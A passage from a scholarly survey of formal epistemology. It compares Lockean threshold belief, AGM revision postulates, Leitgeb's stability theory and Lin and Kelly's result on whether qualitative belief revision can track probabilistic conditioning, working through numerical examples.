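A birdwatcher who sees a hundred white swans can thus conclude that all swans are white only if she already believed "if these hundred are white, all swans are". Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly object that this seems to reduce inductive learning to deduction. Shear and Fitelson reply that evidence can undermine the old beliefs, so that the agent may no longer use them as premises. This explains why she doesn't draw every conclusion that follows from her old beliefs and the evidence. But she could still have deduced each new belief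 she does form, so the objection still has some force.

### How Preservation fails

Let S be "it is snowing" and X be "the train will be on time". The traveller who learns S is sure that the train will be late only if it is snowing, and her threshold for belief is 0.7.

| World | Before | After learning S |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Snow, train on time | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 2. Snow, train late | 0.20 | 0.36 |
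| 3. No snow, train on time | 0.45 | 0 |

She gives X a probability of 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80, so she believes that the train will be on time. The next most probable proposition, that worlds 2 and 3 are the only candidates, has a probability of 0.65, which is below the threshold. Her beliefs are consistent and closed under logical consequence, and they leave open worlds 1 and 3. She has not ruled out snow, because "no snow" has a probability of only 0.45.

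When she learns S, the probability of X falls to 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64, and she stops believing X. This violates Preservation, which requires her to keep the belief. An AGM agent with the same beliefs would expand by S, leaving only world 1, and would believe that the train will be on time despite the snow. The traveller's beliefs are closed and consistent both before and after the news, so the lottery paradox does not cause the disagreement.

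In Shear and Fitelson's example, the agent loses a conditional belief. An urn contains four black circles, three black squares, two red circles and one red square. Someone draws an object at random, and the agent's threshold for belief is 0.85. She believes that if the object is red, it is a circle, because this is true of nine of the ten objects. Then she learns that the object is red. Under AGM, she should keep the conditional and conclude that the object is a circle. But only two of the three red objects are circles, so the probability of a circle is now below her threshold. The conditional was probable mainly because most of the objects are black, and she now knows that the drawn object is not black.

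### The golden ratio

If an agent's beliefs are closed and consistent, this kind of failure can occur only when the threshold is fairly high. Jonathan Weisberg first proved this, and Genin found the simpler argument that Shear and Fitelson present. Suppose the agent believes X, S is consistent with her beliefs, and she drops X on learning S. Let x be the probability of S ∧ X.

- She did not believe S beforehand. If she had, closure would have made her believe S ∧ X, so x would be at least t. P(X | S) is never smaller than x, so she would have kept X. Hence P(S) < t.
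- She drops X, so x/P(S) < t. It follows that x < t · P(S) < t².
- She did not believe "S and X are not both true", because together with X this implies ¬S, and S was consistent with her beliefs. That sentence has probability 1 − x, so 1 − x < t, which means that x > 1 − t.

So x lies between 1 − t and t². This is possible only if t² + t > 1, which means that t is greater than (√5 − 1)/2, the inverse of the golden ratio (about 0.618). The traveller's x is 0.35, which lies between 0.30 and 0.49. At a threshold of 0.6, x would have to be above 0.40 and below 0.36, so no probability function can produce such a case.

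If we lower the traveller's threshold to 0.6, she still believes that the train will be on time after she learns that it is snowing, since 0.64 is now enough. But even before she learns this, her beliefs are no longer closed under logical consequence. She believes that the train will be on time (0.80) and that it will not both snow and the train be on time (0.65). Together these imply that there is no snow, to which she gives only 0.45. If we lower the threshold to 0.55, she also believes at the outset that it is snowing, and her three beliefs contradict each other, as in a lottery with three tickets.

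Subexpansion has the same limit. It is Preservation for an agent who has already learned p, so the argument above applies to her probabilities after learning p. Eva and colleagues prove that Subexpansion is guaranteed if the agent's beliefs are closed and consistent and her threshold is at most 0.618, but that neither condition is enough alone. For every threshold between 0.618 and 1, they construct an agent with closed beliefs who violates Subexpansion.

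A low threshold without closure does not protect a belief when the agent learns something she did not believe to be false. Suppose that the threshold is 0.6 and that, after learning p, an agent assigns probability 0.01 to "q and r", 0.40 to "q and not r" and 0.59 to "r and not q". She believes r, which has probability 0.60, but not "not q", which has probability 0.59. If she then learns q, the probability of r falls to about 0.02.

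Both the original and the revised beliefs must be closed. An agent with a threshold of 0.6 might give probability 0.7 to one world and 0.1 to each of three others. She believes that the first world is actual, and her beliefs are closed. If she learns that it is not actual, the other three worlds each get probability 1/3. For each of them, the probability that it is not actual is then 2/3, so she believes that it is not actual. No world is then compatible with all her beliefs.

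Shear and Fitelson suggest that their result lets AGM theorists apply AGM to beliefs that are less than certain. The result does allow this, but only for very few agents. The limit on open worlds means that someone with closed beliefs and a threshold of at most 0.618 can leave open at most two worlds. Philippa meets this condition as long as she thinks only about the book and the magazine. If she also wonders whether a fair coin landed heads, her two open worlds become four, and she can't have closed beliefs at any such threshold.

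### Learning what one already believes

A weaker form of Preservation gives a Lockean who accepts beliefs that are not closed a reason to prefer a threshold above 0.618. It says that learning something you already believe should not make you give up any other belief. Lockean revision can violate even this requirement. If P(E) and P(X) are both at least t, then P(X | E) can be as low as (2t − 1)/t. With t = 0.7 that is about 0.57, so an agent may believe both E and X, learn E and give up X.

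With a lower threshold, she may even reverse her belief. Suppose that t is 0.6 and that she assigns probability 0.2 to "E and X", 0.4 to "E and not X" and 0.4 to "X and not E". She believes both E and X at 0.6. When she learns E, the probability of not X rises to two thirds, so she now believes not X. Shear and Fitelson show that this cannot happen when t is above 0.618, because (2t − 1)/t is then greater than 1 − t. In *Belief Revision from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2023) compare five AGM principles that limit how beliefs change when new information fits them. Only the principle that rules out such reversals holds on the Lockean view.

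Neither problem arises, at any threshold t, if the agent's beliefs are closed under conjunction. If she believes E and X, she also believes their conjunction, so P(E ∧ X) is at least t, and P(X | E) is at least as high as P(E ∧ X).

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Delgrande drops the assumption, made so far, that the agent becomes certain of whatever she learns. Instead, she receives a report that p from a sensor with a known reliability between 0.5 and 1. She multiplies the probability of each p-world by the reliability and that of every other world by 1 minus the reliability, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. As in Baltag and Smets's event models, the reliability measures how good the report is and does not by itself determine her final probability for p.

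Delgrande's *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Noisy Sensors* gives the example of a sensor that is right 80% of the time about whether a light is on. If an agent starts with probability 0.5 that the light is on, one report that it is on raises this to 0.8, and a second raises it to about 0.94. If she needs 0.9 for belief, she does not believe the first report, which violates the Success postulate. But if the reported proposition had any positive probability at the start, she will believe it after enough reports.

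Delgrande also avoids the lottery paradox by choosing beliefs differently. The agent ranks the worlds by probability and takes the most probable ones, including all ties, until their total reaches the threshold. She believes what is true in all of them, so her beliefs are always closed and consistent. But she loses Inclusion. Suppose that the threshold is 0.97 and that the worlds have these probabilities:

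- "a and b" has 0.96.
- "a and not b" has 0.02.
- The two worlds where a is false have 0.01 each.

She needs the first two worlds to reach 0.97, so she believes a and has no opinion about b. A report that a is true, with reliability 0.8, raises the probability of the first world to about 0.975, which is enough by itself. She now believes b as well, although the report only confirmed a, which she already believed.

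The violation of Inclusion doesn't depend on the report being uncertain, since conditioning on a would raise the first world's probability to about 0.98. A Lockean agent doesn't violate Inclusion here because she already believed "if a then b", which had probability 0.98. Delgrande proposes that a world stay open after a report if it was open before and agrees with the report. This restores Inclusion and Superexpansion, but makes the agent's beliefs depend on her history as well as her current probabilities.

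Preservation fails in Delgrande's model too, and further reports may not help. With a threshold of 0.9, let the four worlds have these probabilities:

- "a and b" and "a and not b" have 0.46 each.
- "b and not a" has 0.06.
- The world where both are false has 0.02.

The agent initially believes a. After a report of b with reliability 0.9, she believes b but no longer believes a. However many times the report of b is repeated, the probability of "a and b" cannot exceed 0.46/0.52 (about 0.885), so she never believes both.

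Flaminio and colleagues try to keep more of the old beliefs by making smaller changes to the probabilities. If p is already believed, the probabilities stay the same. If it isn't, Jeffrey's rule raises the probability of p exactly to the threshold. They prove that Success, Inclusion and Extensionality hold, while Closure, Consistency and Preservation can still fail. If the traveller raises the probability of "snow" from 0.55 to 0.7, "on time" falls only from 0.80 to about 0.75, so she still believes it. But she gives "snow and on time" a probability of only about 0.45, so Closure fails because she believes each claim but not their conjunction.

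### What a defender of AGM can say

The simplest defence is Gärdenfors's view that the traveller never believed her train would be on time, because she gave this a probability of only 0.8. A defender who wants to count ordinary opinions as beliefs has to explain why they should survive evidence against them. Shear and Fitelson reject one possible explanation, that news consistent with an agent's beliefs gives her no reason to change any of them, especially if she already believed it. They argue that learning a sentence she was less than certain of does give her new information, because her probability for it rises, say from 0.7 to 1, even if she already believed it.

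In an example that Goodman and Salow discuss, someone will toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and an agent has a belief threshold of 0.99. She believes that the coin will land heads within seven tosses, which has probability 127/128, or about 0.992. The first toss lands tails. This is consistent with her belief, but the probability is now 63/64, or about 0.984, so she gives the belief up. Preservation requires her to keep it, then and after each further tails. After six tails, she would have to believe that the next toss will land heads, which has probability ½. Goodman and Salow's own theory keeps beliefs closed, so one can reject Preservation without accepting lottery beliefs.

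Shear and Fitelson also criticize AGM revision as riskier than Lockean revision. They prove that whenever Lockean revision leads an agent with closed and consistent beliefs to violate Preservation, an AGM agent in her place ends up believing everything she does and more. If a true belief earns 3 points and a false one loses 7, the traveller who keeps believing that her train will be on time has an expected score of about −0.64 on that belief.

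The defender can reply that this scoring leaves out what Boutilier valued in full beliefs: an agent can reason from several of them together without recalculating. A Lockean agent must check that the conclusion is still probable enough, because beliefs that are each probable can be jointly improbable, as in the lottery. But this reply supports Closure much better than Preservation, because the traveller's beliefs were closed at every stage and she could reason from them freely. To defend Preservation too, the defender needs a stricter account of belief, such as the stability rule, on which a high probability counts as belief only if it would stay high given any evidence consistent with the agent's beliefs.

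## Belief as stable high probability

In *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, Hannes Leitgeb (2012) wants beliefs to be closed under logic but allows them to fall short of certainty, so he rejects both a requirement of probability 1 and a fixed threshold below 1. His stability theory instead requires a belief's probability to be high and to stay high whatever the agent learns that is consistent with the belief.

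### Stable propositions

Suppose that there are finitely many worlds and that each has positive probability. Let r be a number that is at least ½ and less than 1. (The letter r keeps this threshold apart from the Lockean threshold t.) A proposition X is stable at r if

P(X | Y) > r, for every proposition Y that is true at some X-world

Checking every possible Y would be laborious, but there is a shortcut. The most damaging evidence leaves a single X-world w together with all the worlds outside X. After the agent learns it, the probability of X is P(w)/(P(w) + P(¬X)), which is above r exactly when

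P(w) > r/(1 − r) · P(¬X)

Evidence consistent with X lowers the probability of X most when it leaves only the least probable X-world and all the worlds outside X. X is therefore stable exactly when each of its worlds is more than r/(1 − r) times as probable as all the worlds outside X put together. At r = ½, each X-world must be more probable than all those outside worlds combined. At r = 0.75 it must be more than three times as probable, and at r = 0.9 more than nine times. The set of all worlds is stable at every r, because nothing lies outside it.

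The traveller from the Lockean case gave 0.45 to "no snow, on time", 0.35 to "snow, on time" and 0.20 to "snow, late". At r = ½, the first world is not stable by itself, since 0.45 is less than the 0.55 outside it. The first two together are stable, since each is more probable than the third. These are the worlds where X, "the train will be on time", is true, so she believes X. She keeps this belief when she learns that it is snowing, because X then has probability 0.64, which is still above ½. At r = 0.7, X would not be stable, since 0.64 is below 0.7, so she would not have believed it in the first place. At either threshold, she never gives up a belief when she learns something consistent with it.

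### From stable sets to a plausibility order

Stable propositions are nested, meaning that of any two, one contains the other. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are stable at r and neither contains the other. Then some world w₁ is in X₁ but not X₂, and some world w₂ is in X₂ but not X₁. Because X₁ is stable, w₁ is more probable than everything outside X₁, which includes w₂. But because X₂ is stable, w₂ is also more probable than w₁, which is a contradiction.

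The nested stable sets work like Grove's spheres. The worlds in the smallest set are the most plausible, those that the next set adds come second, and so on. To revise by E, the agent finds the smallest stable set X that overlaps E and leaves open only the worlds in both. By Grove's theorem, this revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates. Everything she believes after revising by E also has a probability above r conditional on E, because X is stable and so P(X | E) is above r.

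Leitgeb also proved the converse. Suppose an agent revises by a plausibility order, and whatever she would believe on learning E has a probability above r given E. Let S be a sphere in her order and w any world in S, and let E consist of w and all the worlds outside S. She ranks w above the other worlds in E, so on learning E she would believe that w is the actual world. Hence P(w | E) is above r for every w in S, which is the condition for S to be stable. Every sphere in her order is therefore a stable set.

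Her probabilities and r do not fully determine the order, because she may use only some of the stable sets as spheres. Using all of them gives the unique finest order.

Leitgeb applies the theory to an episode in astronomy that Jon Dorling analysed in 1979. Observations of the moon's acceleration did not fit Newtonian mechanics combined with the assumption that tidal friction is negligible. On Dorling's figures, Newtonian mechanics had a probability of 0.8976 after the observations, and the assumption about friction had 0.003. The probability that Newtonian mechanics is true and friction is not negligible is therefore at least 0.8946. This is far more than three times the probability that this is false, so at r = 0.75 an astronomer with these probabilities believes Newtonian mechanics and rejects the assumption about friction.

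### The strict rule and the Humean thesis

An agent usually has several stable sets, and Leitgeb has given two accounts of how they determine her beliefs, which Mierzewski (2025) distinguishes in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*. Under the stability rule, which Leitgeb published in 2013, the agent's strongest belief is the smallest stable set, and she believes everything that follows from it. Her probabilities and r therefore determine all her beliefs.

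In the later account, *The Humean Thesis on Belief*, Leitgeb follows David Hume in identifying belief with a stably high degree of belief. In one formulation, an agent believes X exactly when P(X | Y) is above a threshold r for every Y that she does not disbelieve. Belief appears on both sides of this condition, so several sets of beliefs can satisfy it, and any stable proposition may serve as the strongest belief.

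If the four worlds have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, the stable sets at r = ½ are the first world alone, the first two worlds, and all four. Under the strict rule, the agent believes that the first world is actual. Under the Humean thesis, she may also leave the first two worlds open, or all four.

On either account, her beliefs fit a Lockean threshold equal to the probability of her strongest belief, which here is 0.6, 0.9 or 1. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change*, prove that the sets that are stable at ½ correspond one to one with the Lockean belief sets that are closed under logical consequence. Leitgeb can therefore keep both closure and the Lockean thesis, but only because the threshold depends on the agent's probabilities. This fits badly with the accuracy argument for the Lockean thesis, which sets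 the threshold in advance according to how bad errors are.

Mierzewski gives as a reason for preferring the strict rule that the agent comes as close as she can to believing everything with a probability above r without giving up stability. But the rule leads to some rash beliefs when r is low. At r = ½, any world with a probability above ½ is a stable set by itself. Philippa, who gave 0.7 to "only the book", would therefore believe that only the book is on the floor, and she would believe it even if she had given it 0.51. A higher r prevents this but leaves fewer stable sets to choose from.

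### Revising by the most plausible worlds

Delgrande, Lakemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Revision in a Probabilistic Setting*, build an account of revision on the strict rule, with r fixed at ½ and every world given a positive probability. They first use the probabilities to rank the worlds, starting with the smallest stable set. They then set those worlds aside, find the smallest stable set among the rest, comparing these worlds only with one another, and repeat until no worlds remain.

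Their example concerns arthritis, a sore back and swollen fingers. Arthritis has a probability of 0.1 and makes both symptoms much more likely. The eight worlds fall into five ranks.

| Rank | Worlds, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | None of the three (0.7695) |
| 2 | Sore back only (0.0855); all three (0.045); swollen fingers only (0.0405); arthritis and sore back (0.030) |
| 3 | Arthritis and swollen fingers (0.015) |
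| 4 | Arthritis only (0.010) |
| 5 | Sore back and swollen fingers (0.0045) |

The second rank ends where it does because its least probable world has probability 0.030, slightly more than the 0.0295 total of the three worlds below it. A more probable world is always at least as plausible as a less probable one, but worlds with different probabilities can share a rank. For example, a sore back alone is nearly three times as probable as arthritis with a sore back, but both have the same rank.

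At first the agent believes that none of the three conditions is present. When she learns of a sore back, she considers the highest-ranked worlds where it is present, which are three worlds in the second rank. She now believes that there is a sore back and that there is arthritis or no swelling in the fingers.

Delgrande and colleagues prove that the ranks match those given by Leitgeb's nested sets. Each world in the first rank is more probable than all lower-ranked worlds combined, so adding the next rank to the first produces a stable set for the full set of worlds. The same holds for each later rank.

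By their representation theorem, revising by the most plausible worlds in this ranking satisfies all eight AGM postulates, as it does for any plausibility order. Conversely, every AGM revision of a consistent belief set comes from some probability function in this way. We can construct one by working upwards from the least plausible worlds, giving all the worlds in a rank equal weights, each greater than the total weight of the ranks below. Each rank together with those above it then forms a stable set, because every world in this set outweighs all the lower ranks combined. The equal weights prevent a smaller stable set from splitting a rank.

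Suppose, for example, that Philippa ranks "only the book" and "only the magazine" together at the top, then "both", then "neither". Weights of 4, 4, 2 and 1 produce this ranking, and dividing them by 11 turns them into probabilities. So, as with Gärdenfors's certainties, the probabilities put no limits on a single revision beyond those of AGM. The difference is that Philippa now believes "only the book or only the magazine" while giving "both" and "neither" probabilities of 2/11 and 1/11.

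### How far to raise the new information

The ranking gives the agent new beliefs but no new probabilities. Delgrande and colleagues use Jeffrey's rule to calculate the new probabilities. When the agent learns p, she raises its probability to some s below 1, because every world must keep a positive probability. Delgrande and colleagues then ask which values of s give her the same beliefs as the ranking.

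Let M be the set of most plausible p-worlds. M must become the smallest stable set, which puts two limits on s. One limit ensures that M is stable, so each world w in M must end up more probable than everything outside M. The worlds outside M are those where p is false, which now total 1 − s, and the less plausible p-worlds:

s · P(w)/P(p) > (1 − s) + s · (P(p) − P(M))/P(p)

Multiplying by P(p) and collecting the terms in s gives

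s > P(p) / (P(w) + P(M))

The limit on s is strictest for the least probable world in M. Some s below 1 always satisfies it, because that world was already more probable than all the less plausible p-worlds together.

The other limit on s ensures that no smaller set N inside M is stable, since otherwise the agent would believe more than the revision allows. By the same calculation, if v is the least probable world in N, then N becomes stable once s is above P(p)/(P(v) + P(N)), so s must not exceed this value for any such N.

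In a worked example, p is true at the worlds A, B and D and false at C. At the start, the smallest stable set contains A, B and C, and D is less plausible, so the most plausible p-worlds are A and B.

| World | p | Before | s = 0.82 | s = 0.85 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 0.40 | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.507 |
| B | true | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.283 | 0.317 |
| C | false | 0.25 | 0.180 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
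| D | true | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.113 | 0.127 |
| Smallest stable set | | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B | A |

Initially, p has probability 0.75 and M has probability 0.65. Since B is the least probable world in M, M is stable only if s is above 0.75/(0.25 + 0.65), or about 0.833. The smaller set {A} becomes stable when s exceeds 0.75/(0.40 + 0.40) = 0.9375, so s must be at most 0.9375. At 0.82, the agent gives p a high probability but still doesn't believe it, which violates Success. At 0.85, she believes what AGM revision requires. At 0.95, A is more probable than all the other worlds together, so she rules out B. That violates Inclusion, because she considered B possible before and p is true there.

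In the arthritis case, s must be above about 0.866 and at most about 0.94, and Delgrande and colleagues choose 0.9. Jeffrey's rule also preserves a useful feature of the original probabilities, which is that given arthritis, a sore back doesn't change the probability of swollen fingers.

### When no value works

The two limits can exclude every value of s. Suppose three worlds have probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and p is true at the first two. The set containing only the first world is not stable, because its probability is not more than 0.50. The second and third worlds are equally probable, so no stable set can contain one without the other. The only stable set contains all three worlds, so the agent has no opinion about p.

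When she learns p, AGM revision should leave the first two worlds open. For those two worlds together to form a stable set, s must be above 0.75/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.75. To keep the first world from being stable by itself, s must be at most 0.75/(0.50 + 0.50) = 0.75, so no value of s meets both conditions.

 

If the new probability s of p is 0.75, nothing changes, because p already has that probability. Any increase raises the probability of the first world above ½, and the agent then believes that it is the actual world. If s is 0.8, for instance, the first world's probability becomes 0.533. Whenever she comes to believe p, she also rules out the second world, which is consistent with p and with everything she believed before, so Inclusion fails.

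Delgrande and colleagues state exactly when this happens. P(p) cancels out when we compare the two limits, so only the probabilities inside M matter. If M contains two worlds, a suitable s exists only if the more probable world is less than twice as probable as the other. A and B, at 0.40 and 0.25, meet this condition, but worlds at 0.50 and 0.25 would not, because the first is exactly twice as probable as the second.

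If the agent respects only the lower limit, which she always can, her revisions satisfy every postulate except Inclusion and Superexpansion. Delgrande and colleagues amend Success and Consistency so that she ignores contradictory input. They suggest that Inclusion and Superexpansion may be too strict a version of minimal change when beliefs rest on probabilities. On the Lockean view, by contrast, these two always hold, and Preservation and Subexpansion can fail. A stable belief survives any news consistent with it, but such news can also make a smaller set of worlds stable, and the agent then believes more than follows logically from her earlier beliefs and the news.

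Flaminio and colleagues point out another difficulty. Suppose that four worlds have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and that p is true at the first three. The agent already believes p, with probability 0.9. The limits allow any s above 9/11 (about 0.818) up to 0.9, so she could respond to the news that p by lowering her confidence in it to 0.85. The advice of Delgrande and colleagues to choose the lowest s that works would even give her a reason to lower her confidence.

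In Flaminio and colleagues' repaired version, the agent's probabilities stay the same if she already believes p. If she does not, she finds the range of values of s, starting just above the lower limit, over which the smallest stable set is the same set of worlds inside M, and she sets s to the midpoint of that range. When the worlds have probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, the range runs from 0.75 to 1, so s is 0.875 and she believes that the first world is actual. The operation is defined for every consistent sentence, but in general it violates Inclusion and Superexpansion.

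Each revision produces a new probability function, so the agent can revise again, though only weakened forms of the usual postulates for repeated revision hold. If she instead becomes certain of p by conditioning on it, the strict rule violates the AGM postulates, and Mierzewski notes that no plausibility order can represent the resulting revisions. Mierzewski (2018) shows in *Probabilistic Stability* that raising r does not in general restore agreement with AGM.

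### How much a stable agent can believe

The main objection to the theory is that it often lets an agent believe almost nothing beyond her certainties. David Makinson and Hans Rott raised this objection for small models, and Douven and Rott tested it on larger ones in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*. Douven and Rott drew probability functions at random, treating all functions over a given number of worlds as equally likely, and counted how often the agent could believe something with a probability below 1.

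| Requirement for belief | 3 worlds | 10 worlds | 1,000 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, r = 0.8 | 41% | 30% | 27% |
| Stability, r = 0.9 | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Stability, r = 0.99 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Lockean, t = 0.9 | 51% | 100% | 100% |

With many worlds, the stability figures settle close to (1 − r)/r. In the cases where the agent could believe something, it was usually very little. At r = 0.9 with ten or more worlds, at least 94% of these cases qualified because the least probable world could be left out. The agent may then believe only that this world is not the actual one.

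Douven and Rott note that r = ½ is an exception, since almost every probability function then allows some uncertain belief. But when there are very many worlds, such beliefs probably rule out only a few of them. The probabilities of the k least probable worlds are then spread roughly like k random points between 0 and the next higher probability. Leaving out those k worlds gives a stable set only if their probabilities add up to less than that next probability. The chance of this is about 1 in k!, which is 1 in 2 for two worlds, 1 in 6 for three and 1 in 24 for four. By this estimate, even the strict rule at r = ½ lets an agent rule out more than three worlds only about one time in twenty.

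The limit on open worlds for closed Lockean beliefs also applies here. An agent who leaves 100 worlds open must assign a probability above 0.99 to any belief she is not certain of.

The random draws are a weak guide to real opinions, which rarely resemble them. The arthritis probabilities yield five ranks because good health is far more common than any illness. The theory gives sensible beliefs when there is a clear normal case and exceptions are much rarer. However, its results depend on how finely we divide the worlds, which is a more serious problem.

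The traveller might also wonder whether a fair coin, tossed in another city, landed heads. Each of her three worlds then splits into two equally probable ones. The four worlds where the train is on time have probabilities of 0.225, 0.225, 0.175 and 0.175, and the other two still total 0.20. Since 0.175 is less than 0.20, "the train will be on time" is no longer stable, and she stops believing it, even though the coin has nothing to do with the train. Only the set of all six worlds is now stable. Any uncertain belief can be lost in this way if we divide the worlds finely enough, because each division shrinks the worlds inside the stable set but leaves the total probability outside it unchanged.

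If 100 lottery tickets are equally likely to win, the only stable set contains all 100 worlds, so the agent believes only that one of the tickets will win. Leitgeb replies that this caution is right, because equal probabilities give her hardly any guidance about what to believe. His reply is convincing for the lottery but not for the traveller, whose probabilities favour a punctual train by four to one however the coin lands.

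To account for the traveller's belief, the stability theory needs one of its basic assumptions, that the probability function covers only the propositions that interest the agent at a given time. When the traveller is thinking only about the weather and the train, she has three worlds and believes that the train will be on time. The assumption also answers Douven and Rott's estimate that someone with a million independent beliefs would need about 10 to the power of 301,030 worlds, because nobody considers all those beliefs at once. Similarly, someone who asks only whether ticket 17 will win has two worlds, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, and believes that it will lose.

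Closure then holds only among beliefs about the same question. Suppose r is 0.9 and the agent asks about several tickets together. If she asks about nine, "none of them will win" has probability 0.91, and she believes it. If she asks about ten, the probability is exactly 0.90, which is not enough, and she no longer believes of any one of them that it will lose. An agent can therefore lose several beliefs merely by considering them together. A defender can say that someone who takes on more chances of error should be more careful, but Leitgeb wanted closure because beliefs seem to support one another's joint consequences.

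## Whether qualitative revision can agree with conditioning

Under the stability rule, an agent who becomes certain of her evidence can end up with beliefs that AGM revision forbids. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, proved that no reasonable rule for forming beliefs removes this conflict.

### The tracking condition

Lin and Kelly start from a question, which is a set of mutually exclusive answers that cover all the possibilities, such as "Which ticket will win?" In small examples the answers are simply the worlds. An acceptance rule α takes a probability function P and returns α(P), the set of answers the agent leaves open. She believes whatever is true on all of them, so her beliefs are always closed under logic. For each P, she also has a method ∗ for revising those beliefs. She tracks conditioning if, for every P and every E with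 P(E) > 0,

α(P) ∗ E = α(P(· | E))

The condition requires an agent to reach the same beliefs whether she forms beliefs from her probabilities and then revises them by E, or conditions her probabilities on E and then forms beliefs. It does not apply when E had probability 0.

Qualitative revision agrees trivially with conditioning if we define the revised beliefs as those obtained from the conditioned probabilities. Lin and Kelly rule this out because the agent would have to consult her probabilities at every revision. They think the reason to have beliefs is to reason with them directly, so the revision method should use something qualitative that she can fix in advance, such as a plausibility order.

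A lottery shows how hard it is for qualitative revision to agree with conditioning. Tickets 1, 2 and 3 win with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, and the agent believes every proposition with probability 0.75 or more, along with everything that follows from these propositions together. She believes that ticket 2 will lose and that ticket 3 will lose, and therefore that ticket 1 will win. Then she learns that ticket 3 has been withdrawn. The probability that ticket 1 will win is now 2/3, below the threshold, so she stops believing that it will win, although she has only learned that it has one fewer competitor.

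Setting different thresholds for different propositions doesn't solve the problem. With at least three tickets and thresholds below 1, either the agent sometimes drops a belief on learning one of its consequences, or she sometimes fails to believe something that she would believe whichever way another question was settled. Raising the thresholds doesn't help here, although it does in a lottery with a fixed number of tickets.

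### Why AGM revision cannot track

Lin and Kelly call an acceptance rule sensible if it meets four conditions:

- **Not sceptical.** For each answer, there is a whole region of probability functions, and not just isolated ones, at which the agent believes that answer.
- **Not opinionated.** There is also a region in which she leaves two or more answers open.
- **Consistent.** She never believes a contradiction.
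- **Corner-monotone.** If she believes an answer, she would still believe it if her probabilities moved in a straight line towards certainty in it.

There is a theorem that, for a question with at least three answers, no sensible rule that tracks conditioning satisfies both Inclusion and Preservation. AGM revision requires both, so it cannot track conditioning. This result does not depend on the other six AGM postulates.

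The proof assumes a rule that meets all these conditions except the second, and shows that the rule must be opinionated. The answers are numbered 1, 2 and 3.

1. Suppose only answers 1 and 3 remain. The agent believes 1 once the odds of 1 to 3 pass some cut-off a. Because the rule is not sceptical, she believes 1 at some function that gives all three answers positive probability. If she then learns that 2 is false, Preservation keeps her belief in 1, and corner-monotonicity extends it to all higher odds. In the same way, she believes 2 against 3 once the odds pass some cut-off b.
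2. Now let all three answers have positive probability, with the odds of 1 to 3 above a and the odds of 2 to 3 below b. If she learned that 2 is false, she would believe 1. By Inclusion, this must follow from what she already believes together with "2 is false", so she already rules out 3. Suppose she left 2 open. Then "1 is false" would be consistent with her beliefs, and by Preservation she would still rule out 3 after learning it, which would leave her believing 2. But the odds of 2 to 3 are too low for that. So she doesn't leave 2 open, and she believes 1.
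3. If she learns that 3 is false, Preservation keeps her belief in 1, and the odds of 1 to 2 stay the same. Every ratio above a/b can arise in this way. So when only 1 and 2 remain, she believes 1 whenever the odds of 1 to 2 are above a/b. Exchanging 1 and 2 in the argument shows that she believes 2 whenever the odds are below a/b.
4. Suppose she left 1 and 2 open, perhaps with other answers, throughout some region of probability functions. By Inclusion and Preservation, learning "1 or 2" would then leave exactly those two open, wherever in the region she started. But the region contains many different ratios of 1 to 2, and she can suspend judgement between them at only one.

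The same argument applies to any pair of answers, so she has no region in which she leaves two open. For example, if she wanted odds of 3 to 1 before believing any answer against any other, a and b would both be 3, and by the proof the cut-off between answers 1 and 2 would have to be 3/3 = 1.

The theorem would fail if either of the first two conditions were dropped. An agent who believes only what has probability 1, as Gärdenfors proposed, tracks conditioning and satisfies both postulates, but she believes an answer only when she is certain of it. An agent who always believes the most probable answer, and leaves several open only when they tie for first place, also does both. Conditioning never changes which of two surviving answers is more probable, so her probabilities serve as a plausibility order, and her revisions are AGM revisions. But she believes an answer with probability 0.34 even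 when the other two have 0.33 each.

The theorem is also compatible with the result that Lockean agents obey AGM when their beliefs are closed and consistent and their threshold is at most 0.618. That result covers only the probability functions for which their beliefs are closed and consistent, whereas an acceptance rule must specify beliefs for every probability function, including the one for a fair three-ticket lottery.

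### Beliefs from odds

Lin and Kelly keep tracking and give up Preservation. In their rule, answer i is more plausible than answer j exactly when

P(i) / P(j) > c

for some fixed c greater than 1. The agent leaves open every answer that has no more plausible rival, which means that she rules out an answer when the most probable one is more than c times as probable. To revise by E, she deletes the answers that E excludes and again leaves open every answer with no more plausible rival among those that remain. Yoav Shoham had proposed this way of revising in 1987, without connecting it to probability.

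The rule tracks conditioning because its order depends only on the ratios between the answers' probabilities, and conditioning preserves the ratio between any two answers that it doesn't rule out. An agent who conditions first gets the same order as if she had deleted the excluded answers from the old one. Once she has the order, she can therefore revise her beliefs without the probabilities. A question with three answers has only nineteen possible orders.

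Lin and Kelly illustrate the loss of Preservation with a story about two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot shows the agent his car keys and driver's licence. Suppose she then gives probability 0.70 to Nogot owning a Ford, 0.18 to Havit and 0.12 to nobody, and that c is 5. Nogot is nearly six times as probable as nobody, so she rules out "nobody" and believes that one of the two owns a Ford. Nogot is only about four times as probable as Havit, so she doesn't rule out Havit. Then she learns that Nogot was pretending. The odds of Havit to nobody are 3 to 2, so she leaves both open and no longer believes that either friend owns a Ford.

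By Preservation, she should conclude that Havit owns one, since the news was consistent with her belief that one of them did. That seems wrong, because her belief rested almost entirely on Nogot's keys. If the probability that Havit owned one had also been more than five times the probability that nobody did, the rule would have kept the belief.

Inclusion still holds because an answer that had no more plausible rival before the evidence has none afterwards, so the agent never rules out an open answer that agrees with the evidence. Preservation fails because eliminating an answer can open up others that were ruled out only because that answer was more plausible. In the example, Nogot is more plausible than nobody, but Havit is neither more nor less plausible than either. This pattern is impossible in a ranking where every two worlds are comparable and ties are transitive.

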